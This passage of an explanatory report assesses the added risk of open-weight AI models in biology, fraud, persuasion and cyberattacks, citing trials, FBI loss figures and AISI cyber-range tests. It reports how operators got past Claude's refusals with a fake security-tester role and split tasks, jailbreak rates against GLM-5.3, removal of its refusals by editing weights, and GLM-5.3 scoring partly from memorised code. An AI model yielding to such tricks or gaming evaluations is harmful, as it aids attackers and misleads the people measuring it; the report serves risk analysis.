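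For the biology tests, the researchers compared the open model with a version of o3 without refusals, which ordinary customers could not get. They treated this version as an upper limit on what an attacker could extract from the public one by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. If o3's safeguards worked well, attackers were getting much less help than that, and an open model of similar ability would add more risk than one would infer from the scores. The comparison with other open models is more informative, because anyone could already download those and remove their refusals.

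OpenAI was also testing its own product. None of these scores measures harm, which depends partly on how many people would try to misuse the model and whether someone who got a good answer could act on it.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether people can act on the answers. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, and their only instruction was safety training and, before the sessions began, four hours of training in how to use AI models.

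Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants received only the goal of each task and had to work out how to reach it and which materials to ask for. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

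Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, but nine successes in total are too few to show whether AI helped or hindered. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by 2.6. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6 per cent, the rate with AI could be between about 1.6 and 17 per cent.

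Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The tasks proved so hard that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results therefore do not show that AI made no difference.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success at a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than the main result. The benefit may be small partly because laboratory skills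 are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial compared AI with the internet and did not compare open release with closed. The participants used hosted models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the filters for dangerous content switched off, so their access was more like that of people using an open model than that of ordinary customers. But they had materials and equipment that a would-be terrorist would have to obtain. They were also beginners, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same models, since experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer.

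The trial also used models from mid-2025. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and developers have released far more capable models since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

A direct test of the marginal risk of open weights would give one group a hosted model with all its safeguards and the other a comparable open model with its safeguards removed. Such evidence is lacking, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the additional risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

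### How small steps add up

Marginal risk has a more basic weakness that better experiments would not fix. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at a serious attack. Five developers then release models one after another, and each model adds one percentage point to that chance.

| Release (invented figures) | Attacker's chance afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since before the first release |
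|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 7% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third | 8% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Fourth | 9% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Fifth | 10% | 1 point | 5 points |

Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of success, and five developers in turn release models that each raise it by one percentage point. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds only one point, but together the five releases double the attacker's chances. A rule that allowed any release adding less than two points would have approved all five. Reporting the relative increase would make matters worse, because the first release raises the risk by 20 per cent and the fifth by only 11 per cent, so later releases would look safer even as the total risk grew.

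The last two columns of the table differ only in their baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two options: a "pre-AI" baseline, which is a world without modern AI, and a "post-AI" baseline, which is the riskiest models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they were inconsistent about which baseline they use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some developers compare a model with human performance or with their own previous model. The paper describes the danger of a shifting baseline as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises unnoticed.

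*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research centre GovAI, reports that certain companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. If a careless developer moves first, a careful one may then follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also count the models they expect from rivals, each can behave recklessly because it assumes the others will, even if none was careless to begin with. Suppose two developers are about to release equally capable models in the same week. Each can correctly argue that its own release adds no risk, given the other's, although the world would be safer if neither went ahead. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* dismisses the idea of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems.

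Marginal risk is the right measure of the difference one decision makes, provided that the developer describes the alternative honestly. If attackers can already download a model that gives them a 9 per cent chance of success, a developer that withholds an equivalent one protects nobody and gives up whatever good its release would have done. But nobody can use marginal risk to judge whether the total risk has become too high.

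The usual reply is to also set an absolute threshold, which limits the total risk. In the invented example, a ceiling of 8 per cent would have allowed the first three releases and stopped the fourth. Wallace and colleagues agree that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could push capabilities to dangerous levels without a clear jump in any one release.

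Older industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues mention that US aviation rules allow at most one failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing per billion flight hours. For each nuclear plant, British regulators regard an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

AI has no comparable limit on risk yet. Engineers can use long records to estimate how often a pump or an engine part fails, but nobody has such records for AI-assisted biological attacks, which depend on what people decide to do. GovAI notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, which probably explains much of the appeal of using marginal risk. Most AI developers instead use capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's "High" level, which trigger extra precautions when a model can do certain things. A capability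 threshold is only a rough substitute for a limit on risk because it doesn't account for the number of attackers or the quality of defences. Unlike a marginal-risk standard, though, it doesn't loosen when a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

An absolute limit also needs an agreement between developers, or a government, to enforce it. One developer can't hold down a total to which many others contribute, and the developer whose release would cross the line may have added no more than those before it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) ask developers to check periodically whether the accumulated growth in capabilities has shifted the appropriate threshold for release, and they tie the form of release to the assessed risk. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so such demands don't come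 only from critics of open release.

### A baseline that moves every few months

Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On the index behind this estimate, which combines the results of many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate put the lag at three months and about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly since October 2025.

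Other estimates of the lag are longer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research that puts it at six to twelve months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. It suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months. An average over many skills can also hide differences between them, and the UK AI Security Institute has measured the gap in cyber skills separately.

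On any of these estimates, an assessment of marginal risk goes out of date quickly. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, but anyone repeating the comparison now would have to include Kimi K3. They would find a smaller marginal risk for gpt-oss than in 2025, although the model has not changed.

The lag also affects how much harm a developer can attribute to its own decision. In the invented email scam, the new open model added $80,000 a month in losses. If another developer would have released an equivalent open model four months later anyway, the first release only brought those losses forward, and its marginal harm is four months of losses, or $320,000, rather than an indefinite loss. The calculation is sound, but it depends on a forecast about competitors that the developer has an incentive to believe. The forecast may also become self-fulfilling if each developer releases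 early because it expects the others to.

Marginal risk is likely to be greatest for the first open model with some dangerous ability. Until its release, only closed models have the ability, and their developers can still intervene. Once its weights are published, later open models with the same ability add much less risk. The gpt-oss study was an easier case, because similar open models already existed and the main question was whether the new one was much better. The developer of the first such model has no comparable open model, so it has to compare its model with closed ones. To do that, it needs to know how well their safeguards work against determined attackers.

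## Fraud, impersonation and manipulation

Brammer puts fraud first among the malicious uses she expects to grow as access to models widens. Most frauds take far less skill than making a biological weapon, and criminals ran romance scams and fake investment firms long before chatbots existed. Wider access to frontier models increases fraud only if those models let criminals steal more than they could with older and cheaper tools. Whether they do depends on the part of the fraud.

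### What a fraudster needs at each step

**Choosing victims.** Many fraudsters barely choose their victims. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers and waited for replies. This requires a list of numbers but no AI. Careful targeting takes more work. Anthropic (2025) reports that a criminal used AI to analyse stealer logs (passwords and other data that malware copies from infected computers) and build profiles of the victims. A model that reads quickly is useful for this, but it probably doesn't need to be a frontier model.

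The scam networks that OpenAI banned in 2025 mostly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and produce content for social media. People who joined one group's WhatsApp chat saw half a dozen apparent investors discussing their trades. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. An ordinary hosted model does this well, and a small downloaded one is probably good enough.

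**Imitating a voice or face.** Cloning a voice or swapping a face takes specialised audio or image software, and a chatbot can at most advise on it. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) mentions ChatGPT users, probably in China, who asked for guidance on face-swapping software. Criminals try these fakes even when they are imperfect. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes fake job applicants in video interviews whose lips do not match their voices, and who do not appear to cough when a cough is heard.

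**Sustaining the conversation.** Keeping a target talking is the most laborious step, and scam centres employ many people to do it, some of them apparently victims of trafficking. Some operators pasted a target's message into ChatGPT and asked it to reply in the voice of a fake investment expert. A fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes this combination as unusual. Better models could make the most difference at this step, because a chatbot that could stay in character for weeks and judge when to ask for money would let a gang grow without recruiting anyone.

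OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used AI to make images of passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and a cryptocurrency trading screen. Such images help persuade victims to pay, but to receive the money the network still needs a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet, which no model can supply.

So frontier models are not currently essential to any of the five steps. OpenAI found that most of the scammers it banned had added AI to their existing methods to work faster and on a larger scale. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers scams among other abuses between December 2025 and August 2026, found no misuse of Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is limited evidence that criminals don't need those models, because the models'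 stricter safeguards may have stopped criminals from getting anything useful out of them.

Fraudsters also gain less than other criminals from downloading a model, because a host has trouble recognising their requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places translating a text or creating a website in a "gray zone", where the request may be innocent or part of a crime. A fraudster who asks for a warm reply to "I miss you" looks like any other customer. Brammer raises the grade for malicious use by two steps between a query API and a gated download, which seems too steep for fraud by text message. For this kind of fraud, the number of people who can use a model probably matters more than the level of access each of them has.

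The main weakness of this argument is that developers can report only on the use of models they host. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators use different models at different points in their work. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped his work on the software but not the platform. A fraud gang could also run its chatbots on local models, where no developer would see them.

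### What the loss figures measure

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Total reported losses that year were $20.877 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026).

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
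| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3% |
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as a manager or supplier to get a company to pay them. "Distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, get a lot of attention, but victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to them.

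The FBI compares the $632 million with the $8.6 billion lost to all investment fraud and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That is probably true, since a well-translated message doesn't reveal whether AI was used, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Much of the other $8 billion may have gone to fraudsters who didn't use AI. The $632 million may also include fraud committed without AI, for instance if a victim mentioned AI only because the fraudster was selling a bogus "AI trading" program.

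Losses to phishing and spoofing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender to get passwords or money, rose from $19 million in 2023 to $70 million in 2024 and $216 million in 2025. Chatbots may have contributed, but complaints that mention AI account for only $10 million of the 2025 figure, and a few very large thefts or a change in reporting could also produce such a jump.

None of these figures shows whether the model used was frontier or older, hosted or downloaded. Even a perfect count of AI-assisted fraud would not give the marginal risk, because some victims would have been defrauded anyway. Estimating that risk takes an experiment in which some people deal with an AI and others with a human.

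### Can AI persuade better than people?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion with political arguments and a charity appeal instead of scams. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

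AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. Ordinary online workers raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, been paid to research them and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved to 9.7 points, still about 4 points behind the AI in the same experiment.

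The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

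A criminal using AI to pose as a lover or a relative cannot send 300 words in under a second without exposing the deception. The AI would have to slow down, and would lose its persuasive advantage over the best humans. It would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater, at least about policy, and most scam-centre workers are presumably not that good. A fake investment adviser has more freedom to send long, detailed messages.

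In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. Of the experiments, this one is the closest to fraud because people parted with money. But they were giving small sums they had just received to a real charity, so one can't infer how many people would hand their savings to a stranger.

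The experiments also do not show whether AI persuasion requires a frontier model. The researchers tested only hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, not downloadable ones. One was ChatGPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Current downloadable models are probably not much less persuasive than ChatGPT-4o, but the experiments did not test this.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation with an AI is therefore unlikely to change many votes unless it takes place shortly before an election. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations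 sustain the effect.

A campaign would also have to get people to talk to its chatbot for 15 minutes, which the researchers paid people to do. Some real influence operations are much simpler. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to draw cartoons and write short comments attacking American technology policy, though an older model could have written the comments.

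Restricting access would not clearly make politics safer. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could give more influence to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their models promote. Cheap, widely available models could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. They could also help a covert propagandist, who alone would decide whether a downloaded model's claims have to be true.

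### Sexual images made without consent

NTIA and Kapoor et al. both found that downloadable image models have a much clearer record of harm. The models responsible are small and several years old, so holding back today's frontier models would do little to reduce that harm.

Safeguards also matter more for sexual images than for fraud, because a host can often recognise a request for a naked picture of a real person but can't easily tell that a translation is meant for a scam. The harm also takes fewer steps, since a fraudster has to win a victim's trust and collect a payment, while a sexual image of a child is harmful as soon as it exists and one of a classmate does damage as soon as somebody shares it.

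This kind of abuse hardly shows up in loss figures. Extortion was the second most common crime among the FBI's AI-related complaints, with 1,764 cases, but it accounted for less than $3 million of the $893 million in reported losses. The category covers more than sexual extortion, which the FBI names as one of the causes of the rise in online crime against minors. People aged 17 or younger filed 355 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losses of about $126,000 in total.

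The FBI marked 214 of the year's AI-related complaints as crimes against children. That count is a poor measure of how common such images are, because a child may tell a parent or a school instead of the FBI, or tell nobody. The FBI also passed more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but that number covers all online crime, with or without AI. The complaints also don't show which images came from downloaded models.

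### Defences that work whatever the model

Several defences against fraud work equally well whether a message comes from a frontier model, a downloaded one or a person. Email providers scan messages and the network traffic of their senders, and operating systems warn users about malicious downloads. A bank can delay a large payment to a new recipient and ask the customer about it. A company can require a second employee to confirm any change to a supplier's bank details by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

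The same habit defeats a cloned voice. Someone who gets a desperate call that seems to be from a grandchild can hang up and ring the grandchild's usual number, which exposes the fraud however good the imitation is. These checks fail if the victim is too frightened to make them or believes a story about why the bank must not know. Cryptocurrency is a more serious gap, because a victim usually can't reverse a transfer. It was involved in about three-quarters of the losses that the FBI linked to AI.

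Messaging and social media companies can remove the accounts fraudsters use to reach people. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp, which can see scams whatever AI model the scammers use. In an earlier case, WhatsApp banned a gang's investment groups, and the gang told its targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups. Removing accounts makes fraud more expensive but doesn't end it. Removing a sexual image limits how many people see it but can't recover copies others have already saved.

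Wide access to chatbots also helps potential victims. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud. These counts are a poor measure of the balance of harm, since a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people. Still, an ordinary hosted model is good enough to identify a suspicious text as a scam, which may protect the recipient's savings.

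## Attacks on computer networks and infrastructure

Who can use a frontier model, and on what terms, matters more for hacking than for fraud. An ordinary chatbot writes well enough to deceive people, but a hacker has to find a weakness in software and turn it into a working attack, which the best models of 2026 do far better than those of 2025.

### From the office network to the machinery

A power company, waterworks or hospital usually runs two kinds of computer network. The office network carries email, bills and patient records. The control network, which engineers call operational technology, links the machines that open valves, start generators or keep a room cold. An attacker who wants to cause physical damage often enters through the office network, because its users open emails and visit websites. They must then find a route to the control network, work out what the equipment does,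 and send it harmful commands before staff or automatic safety devices intervene.

A model could help with much of an attack on a computer network. It could look for systems that a company exposes to the internet, search their software for flaws, write a program that takes advantage of a flaw (an "exploit"), and then move from one computer to the next. Skilled hackers already do all of these things, so the model mainly adds speed and labour, and lets less skilled people attempt an attack. It would probably help less with the last step of an attack on infrastructure, damaging physical equipment. Whether a wrong command breaks a pump depends on the particular plant, its safety cut-offs and whether the staff can run it by hand, and outsiders rarely know these details.

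Attackers can stop a service without reaching the network that controls its equipment. A hospital that loses its patient records may have to turn people away even if its scanners still work. In 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline after criminals attacked its office computers.

Some physical equipment is also badly protected. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), a news summary based on MIT Technology Review, mentions a cyberattack that overheated fridges at hundreds of French supermarkets. The heat, which reached 120 degrees Fahrenheit (49 Celsius), spoiled food and started fires. The summary does not link the attack to AI, so the attack is better evidence of how vulnerable such equipment already is than of how much AI models add to the risk.

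### AISI's simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models' hacking skills with narrow tasks and "cyber ranges". Each narrow task tests one skill, such as breaking into a web application. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack on its own.

The better known of the two ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network, with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's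 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 per cent, and with 6 in 10, from about 26 to 88 per cent. The apparent improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be luck, at least on this cyber range. Luck is much less likely to explain why several models can now finish an attack that none could finish before April.

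The second range, Cooling Tower, is closer to an attack on infrastructure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. The later version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

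Both ranges are easier than a real target. The model starts with access to the network, so AISI does not test the initial break-in, although some narrow tasks test skills that an intruder would use for it. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

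The evidence on physical equipment is even thinner, consisting of three successful runs by one model on one simulation. Human teams train in more realistic conditions at Locked Shields, a NATO cyber defence exercise. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, built an environment for the exercise with nearly 70 pieces of real industrial control equipment. AISI has not published a comparable test of AI models on real equipment defended by people.

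In other respects, AISI's results understate what models can do. It limited each attempt on a range to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. On the narrow tasks, it set the limit at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Even so, the later Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a margin too large to measure, because the tasks are no longer hard enough.

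### The gap as preparation time

All the models that have finished AISI's ranges are closed. In July 2026 AISI studied how long it takes before anyone can download a model with similar skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with earlier closed models. For each open-weight model, it counts the months since the release of the closed model with the most similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made its own comparison for GLM-5.2.

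| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

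AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months between open and closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models it tested through most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag for V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best of its time.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a new hacking skill, defenders with access to one can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If the lag is four months, they have about four months before people can download a similar model without the developer's controls.

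The idea is useful because it replaces an abstract debate about openness with a deadline, but the extra time helps only those who can use it. A software company with early access to the closed model can start fixing its products immediately. A regional hospital without access has to wait for its suppliers to release fixes, and by then part of the four months has gone. Meanwhile, criminals may also be able to deceive the closed model into giving them some help.

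AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag applies only to hacking, not to other fields such as biology. It gives less weight to the range results because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model that stalls there lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Most importantly, the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, since GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had only caught up with models from February and earlier.

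At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt on a range cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker using a cheap model can try dozens of weakly defended networks for the price of one attempt with an expensive model, and a defender can check dozens of systems for the same price. However, V4-Pro is weaker at hacking, so its attempts are the least likely to succeed.

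### An espionage campaign that used Claude

Most of these figures come from simulations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a real case in which a group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

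The group connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools, many of them free to download, and let it explore networks, look for flaws, test stolen passwords and sort the data it found. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and made a handful of decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it. To get round Claude's refusals, the operators pretended to work for a security company testing its clients' defences and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

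The operators had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords wrongly reported as working or public information presented as a secret discovery. Anthropic published few of the technical traces that security companies normally share after an attack, so outsiders could not easily verify its account.

The case is evidence that closing a model does not make it safe. A group with a plausible story got substantial help from a model even though its developer could monitor every request. But Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, the victims would have had to discover the intrusion themselves.

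In 2025, a group that wanted to avoid detection in this way would have had to use a weaker model, but Anthropic argued a year later that this was no longer the case.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and presented it as unusually good at security work. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model for this work in controlled environments. At first Z.ai gave only selected security partners access, and it released the weights after a two-week delay. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted by Baptista and Chen for Reuters, believed that no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

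*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic researchers on 29 September, argues that GLM-5.3 has skills like those of Mythos Preview but no meaningful safeguards, and that it significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. Its main evidence comes from ExploitBench, which tests models on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14 per cent), a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that on a harder internal test GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of tasks and Mythos in 6 per cent, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed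 every task.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model directly. In one session, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read the files of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash started from public information about two known flaws and built an attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 in fees. All the tests ran in isolated environments, so no outside system was at risk.

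The researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the method, but the same methods failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The least successful method, at 64 per cent, was a deceptive prompt that gave the model a role to play, much like the one GTG-1002 had used on Claude a year earlier. Claude's result suggests that a developer can fix such a weakness in a model it hosts, though Anthropic ran the test itself and skilled attackers may find other ways in. The researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights to suppress its refusals. According to TecnoAndroid's *GLM-5.3 di Z.ai*, this cost about €3,800 in computing, and Anthropic thinks an experienced group could do it for about €1,000.

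Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute. It sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open-weight models, and it is considering going public. Its conclusion therefore needs checking against other sources.

Two other testers support part of the claim. CAISI, which published its assessment twelve days before Anthropic, is also American and has its own reasons to watch Chinese models closely, but it does not sell a competing product. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports CAISI's findings that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and about four months behind the leading American systems. That agrees well with Anthropic's comparison, since Mythos Preview came out in April.

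The security firm Irregular ran the other check, which used 13 simulated attacks based partly on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The tests were not identical, but the gap in results is large enough to suggest that GLM-5.3 remains well behind the best closed models at long attacks. AISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier on single tasks than on attacks against a whole network.

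Irregular also found reason to distrust some of the high scores. It planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 had partly relied on its memory of the original code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original can spot a planted change by comparison, but this does not help it find a flaw that was there from the start. Closed models also rely on memory in this way. Z.ai's headline figure of 84.5 per cent on the CyberGym benchmark deserves similar caution because CyberGym uses known flaws. The previously unknown flaws that GLM-5.3 found with Anthropic's researchers are better evidence of skill, though the researchers' expertise may have contributed.

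Z.ai answered within hours. In the reply that TecnoAndroid reports, Li Zixuan, who heads its global operations, did not dispute the test results. He wrote that companies widely use Z.ai's models to defend themselves, and that GLM-5.3 had helped to protect 389 open-source projects and had found 4,249 flaws in them. TecnoAndroid adds an example from July, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. It used GLM-5.2 because Claude's safeguards had blocked part of the work.

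Both companies can be right. Anthropic's tests show that GLM-5.3 can help attackers, and the Hugging Face case shows that GLM-5.3's predecessor helped a defender after a closed model had refused. Neither shows how many attacks GLM-5.3 has caused or prevented. According to Epoch AI, people who think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos argue that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests and its release led to no catastrophe. That is mildly reassuring about closed models but is little evidence about GLM-5.3, because Z.ai cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies the way OpenAI can with GPT-5.5.

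A state or a successful ransomware gang could buy the hardware needed to run GLM-5.3, and smaller groups could rent it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on three NVIDIA H200 processors costing roughly $100,000 in total. Tom's Hardware objects that running the model at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, and this will stop an amateur with a laptop.

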